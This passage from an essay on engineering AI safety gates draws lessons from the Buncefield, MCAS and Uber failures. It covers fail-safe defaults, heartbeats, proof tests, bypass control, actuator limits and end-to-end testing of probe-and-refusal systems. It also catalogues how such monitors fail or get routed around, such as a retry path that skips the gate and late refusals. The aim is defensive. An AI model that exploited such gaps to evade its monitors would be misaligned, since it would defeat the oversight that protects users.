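| Failure | Example | Engineering defence | Counterpart in an AI gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent monitor | The Buncefield gauge sticks below its alarm levels | A default state, heartbeat checks and comparison with another measurement | Hold back text that has no score, and check that scores still vary |
| Spurious trip | MCAS reacts to a wrong angle | Comparison of several sensors, preferably of different kinds | Ask a second classifier before a costly action |
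| Lost link between trigger and actuator | An on-screen stop button has no connection to the valves | A test of the whole chain | Send planted cases through the live product |
| Stuck actuator | Corrosion holds a shut-off valve open | Partial-stroke tests, full proof tests or a second valve | Test refusals after each model update, and keep a prewritten one in reserve |
| Bypass left on | A lowered test lever disables the high-level switch | Locks, permits, time limits and visible warnings | Give every exemption an expiry date |
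| Harmful action | MCAS pushes the nose down repeatedly | Limits on the strength and number of actions | Limit steering strength and automatic account suspensions |

At Buncefield, a red button on the control-room screen appeared to close all the valves on a tank, but the installers had never connected it, and several supervisors didn't know this. The missing connection probably had no effect on the accident, since nobody knew the tank was overfilling, but it shows that a control can look complete when part of it is missing.

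### Block or allow when the signal disappears

The spring-loaded valves described earlier close when the power fails, so a broken cable shuts down the plant. Everyone notices a shutdown, whereas a loss of protection could go unnoticed.

Intervening when the monitoring signal fails works only if intervening is safer than doing nothing. Doing nothing is safer for MCAS, because losing it makes the control column feel too light in some rare manoeuvres, while a wrong nose-down command can crash the aircraft. Boeing's revised software therefore compares the two angle-of-attack sensors and stops MCAS from using the reading if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees.

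When the probe stops giving scores, the chat assistant can either block replies or let them through. Suppose one exchange in 10,000 is dangerous and a prewritten refusal always works. Blocking every reply during an outage is better if a dangerous answer is more than about 10,000 times as bad as a needless refusal. In the earlier example, with a less reliable refusal vector, the gate was worth using for ratios between about 12 and 222,000. That range includes ratios on both sides of 10,000, so a company that is right to use a gate must still decide separately what happens when its monitor goes down.

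The right response to a missing signal also depends on why it is missing. If the probe crashes on one request but works on all the others, that request may be unusual or designed to make the probe fail, so it is sensible to block it, and doing so disrupts only that request. If the whole monitoring service goes down, blocking affects everyone. A suitable fallback model could keep harmless conversations going, and an agent could pause by default at the next safe stopping point.

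### Heartbeats and stuck readings

A heartbeat is a short message that one component sends at regular intervals to show that it is still running. If the messages stop, the receiver switches to its default state. Suppose the probe's server sends one every second, and the gate reacts after three seconds of silence. An assistant that writes 80 tokens per second could send 240 unchecked tokens in that time. The company can avoid this gap by requiring a score for each batch of text before showing it to the user.

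A heartbeat shows that a component is running, not that its output is correct. The stuck gauge at Buncefield, for example, still displayed a plausible level. The pipeline had been delivering about 550 cubic metres an hour. At that rate, it would add about 1,400 cubic metres, almost a quarter of the tank's capacity, between the time the gauge stuck and the time petrol began to spill, but the display showed no increase. Later versions of the gauging system could sound an alarm when the level didn't match the filling data.

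A faulty update could make a probe score every exchange 0.02. The server would keep sending heartbeats, and users would notice nothing. To catch this fault, the company can send the probe two stored prompts every minute, one that should score high and one that should score low. The company can also compare the number of replies users received with the number of scores in the log to detect a route that bypasses the probe.

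### Proof tests and partial-stroke tests

A full proof test checks the whole protective function. For a tank, this means raising the level at the sensor or simulating the rise as realistically as possible, confirming that the valve closes, and returning everything to normal. Because this usually interrupts production, operators can't do it often.

A partial-stroke test moves the valve a short way and back while the plant keeps running. This can reveal a stuck valve, but not whether the valve would close fully or leak once closed. If partial tests find a fraction θ of hidden faults, the average probability of failure on demand is approximately

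θ · λ · τ₁ / 2 + (1 − θ) · λ · τ₂ / 2

where λ is the fault rate, τ₁ the time between partial tests and τ₂ the time between full tests. Take the earlier component with two hidden faults per million hours. A full test once a year gives a failure probability of 0.88%. Adding monthly partial tests that find 60% of the faults lowers it to 0.39%.

The equivalent for an AI system is to run the actuator on a small scale. A company with a switch that stops all its agents could use it regularly on one test agent. This would show that the command reaches the agent and stops it, but not that the switch can stop thousands at once. The company would still need an occasional full test, perhaps during planned maintenance.

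The last step of any test is to check that the protection is working again. This check was especially important at Buncefield because the lever had a position that disabled the switch. After the accident, the manufacturer added a pin that stops the lever from dropping below horizontal, which is safer than relying on someone to refit a padlock. A comparable change for an AI gate would be a test mode that can turn off protection only for test accounts.

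### Control of bypasses

Operators sometimes need to switch protection off, for example to replace a sensor without shutting down the plant. Good practice is to require written permission from a named person, set a time limit, keep a warning visible while protection is off, and provide other protection in the meantime.

Staff at Buncefield had been running tanks without working high-level switches well before the accident. They knew by early April 2004 that the earlier switch on Tank 912 was broken, but they kept using the tank, and a new switch didn't arrive until July. Another busy petrol tank had no working switch for at least nine months. Perhaps nobody thought of this as bypassing the switches, but it had the same effect.

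The bypass in Tempe was part of the design. Volvo's emergency braking turned off every time Uber's system took control, so a time limit or a reminder wouldn't have helped. The NTSB criticised Uber for removing this layer of protection without fully replacing it. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's braking available during automated driving.

An AI company may exempt security researchers from a classifier, or turn the classifier off while engineers investigate an outage. Suppose an exemption covers 1% of the chat assistant's million daily exchanges, and these are dangerous as often as the rest. About one dangerous exchange a day then goes unchecked, or about 90 if the exemption stays in place for three months after the research ends. An automatic expiry date would prevent this even if everyone forgot about the exemption.

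### Limits on what the actuator can do

Boeing's changes to MCAS limited the harm it could do if its trigger was wrong. The new software lets MCAS activate once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and not again until the angle has returned to a low value. MCAS also stops moving the stabiliser while the pilots can still raise the nose with the column. A separate monitor compares the two flight control computers and shuts down erroneous stabiliser commands, much like the monitor-actuator pair in a car.

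An AI company can limit an automatic action in the same way. With the earlier error rates, the chat assistant's trigger fires about 46 times an hour. If each firing suspended an account, a limit of 200 suspensions an hour would rarely be reached in normal use. But if a faulty update made the trigger fire on everything, the limit would keep the system from locking out every user before an engineer noticed. The company could still stop individual replies after reaching the limit, so some protection would remain.

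A limit that is too strict can make the actuator useless. Uber's system could brake at no more than 7 metres per second squared, and its braking could increase by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. It therefore needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking but recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. These limits would have reduced the harm from a false alarm, but they made the braking too weak for an emergency detected late.

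### Sensors that fail in different ways

The revised MCAS comparison would have detected the 21-degree disagreement on the Lion Air flight. With two sensors, software can detect a fault but can't identify which sensor is wrong. A third sensor would allow the voting described earlier, although one calibration mistake could still affect all three if they are of the same type.

Even sensors of different types don't help if the software combines them badly. Uber's car had radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and its system reported no sensor faults on that trip. But a single process used all the readings to classify objects and predict their paths, and it lost track of where the woman had been. Similarly, a company would gain little from adding a text classifier to its probe if it used one faulty rule to decide what to do with both scores.

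The company can also use disagreement between monitors as a warning. If the probe and the classifier usually agree but suddenly differ on many exchanges, one of them may have broken. The company can investigate before it has any labelled examples of missed hazards.

### Testing an AI gate from end to end

To test the whole gate, a developer can plant cases with known correct outcomes in the live product. In the chat example, the test might work as follows:

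1. The developer prepares dangerous requests, along with harmless ones that resemble them, and writes down the expected result for each.
2. Test accounts send these requests by every route a customer can use, such as the website, the phone app, the developer interface and the retry button.
3. For each case, the developer records the score, the trigger's decision, the text that reached the test account and the time each step took.
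4. In a separate copy of the system, the developer stops the probe, delays its scores and disconnects the refusal, to check that the system enters the right default state each time.
5. The developer confirms that the live gate is working normally and removes the planted cases from the usage statistics.

Removing the test cases matters because the assistant receives only about 100 dangerous requests a day. If the developer forgot to remove 200 test cases, that number would appear to triple.

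Suppose the developer sends 50 dangerous requests by each of the four routes. The probe fires on 190 of the 200, so a test of the classifier alone would give a success rate of 95%. But the retry button runs old code that bypasses the gate, so 48 of the flagged requests still get full answers. In seven other flagged cases, the refusal appears after the dangerous part of the answer. The system therefore stops only 135 of the 200 requests, or 67.5%, and retraining the probe would not fix the retry code or the late refusals.

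A few test cases per route each day are enough to catch a completely broken connection, because the fault affects every request on that route. Measuring the probe's error rate takes many more cases, so the developer can run a small test for broken connections every day and a large test of the error rate after each model update.

The planted cases need to go through the same steps as real ones. At Buncefield, raising the test lever activated the alarm circuit without moving the floating lid that was supposed to set it off, so the test checked the circuit but not the whole path from the fuel to the alarm. An AI test would have a similar gap if it used a code word that the software recognised before the probe read the text. The test could then pass even if the probe had stopped working.

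### Unknown hazards and systematic faults

One objection to borrowing these methods is that they assume engineers can list hazards in advance and that parts fail at random, as a corroding valve does. A learned monitor fits neither assumption, because it may miss requests that nobody thought to test and its misses are repeatable.

Safety engineering has methods for faults that aren't random, which IEC 61508 calls systematic faults. These are mistakes in specification, design, installation or maintenance that cause the same failure whenever the same conditions arise. The missing padlock and MCAS's reliance on a single sensor were both systematic faults. The main defences are clear written requirements, tests traced to those requirements, independent reviews, and reassessment whenever something changes.

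These practices can also help with AI systems. If every route to the user were required to pass through the gate, a reviewer would check the retry button, and if changes required formal review, the developer would test an old probe on a new model. But the practices work only if people carry them out carefully. The certified design of the 737 MAX included a warning for disagreeing sensors, but neither Boeing nor the FAA noticed during development and certification that the warning was missing.

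A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each claim. Anyone writing one for an AI gate would have to explain why the test cases resemble real use, what happens when the monitor fails, and what evidence would show that the argument no longer holds. A safety case is more useful than a single detection score because it shows which assumptions nobody has tested.

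Buncefield also shows the danger of relying on such documents. The site had a safety report, a related document that the law required. A contractor wrote it, the operating company's board never examined it, and parts of it did not match conditions on the site. According to the COMAH Competent Authority, the site's audits checked whether safety systems existed but not whether anyone used them or they worked.

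Some hazards that look unforeseeable are known, but the design doesn't account for them. People often cross roads away from crosswalks, and the NTSB treated the Uber system's limitations as an anticipated risk that the company had managed badly. A careful hazard analysis could have addressed that risk, but it would help much less against a user who invents a new way to disguise a dangerous request.

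Safety engineering is therefore most useful for the parts of an AI gate whose correct behaviour developers can specify, including its connections, default states, bypasses and limits. Developers can also use it to restrict what they rely on a probe to do, for example by writing the length limit described earlier into the safety case, but it can't make the probe recognise every dangerous request.
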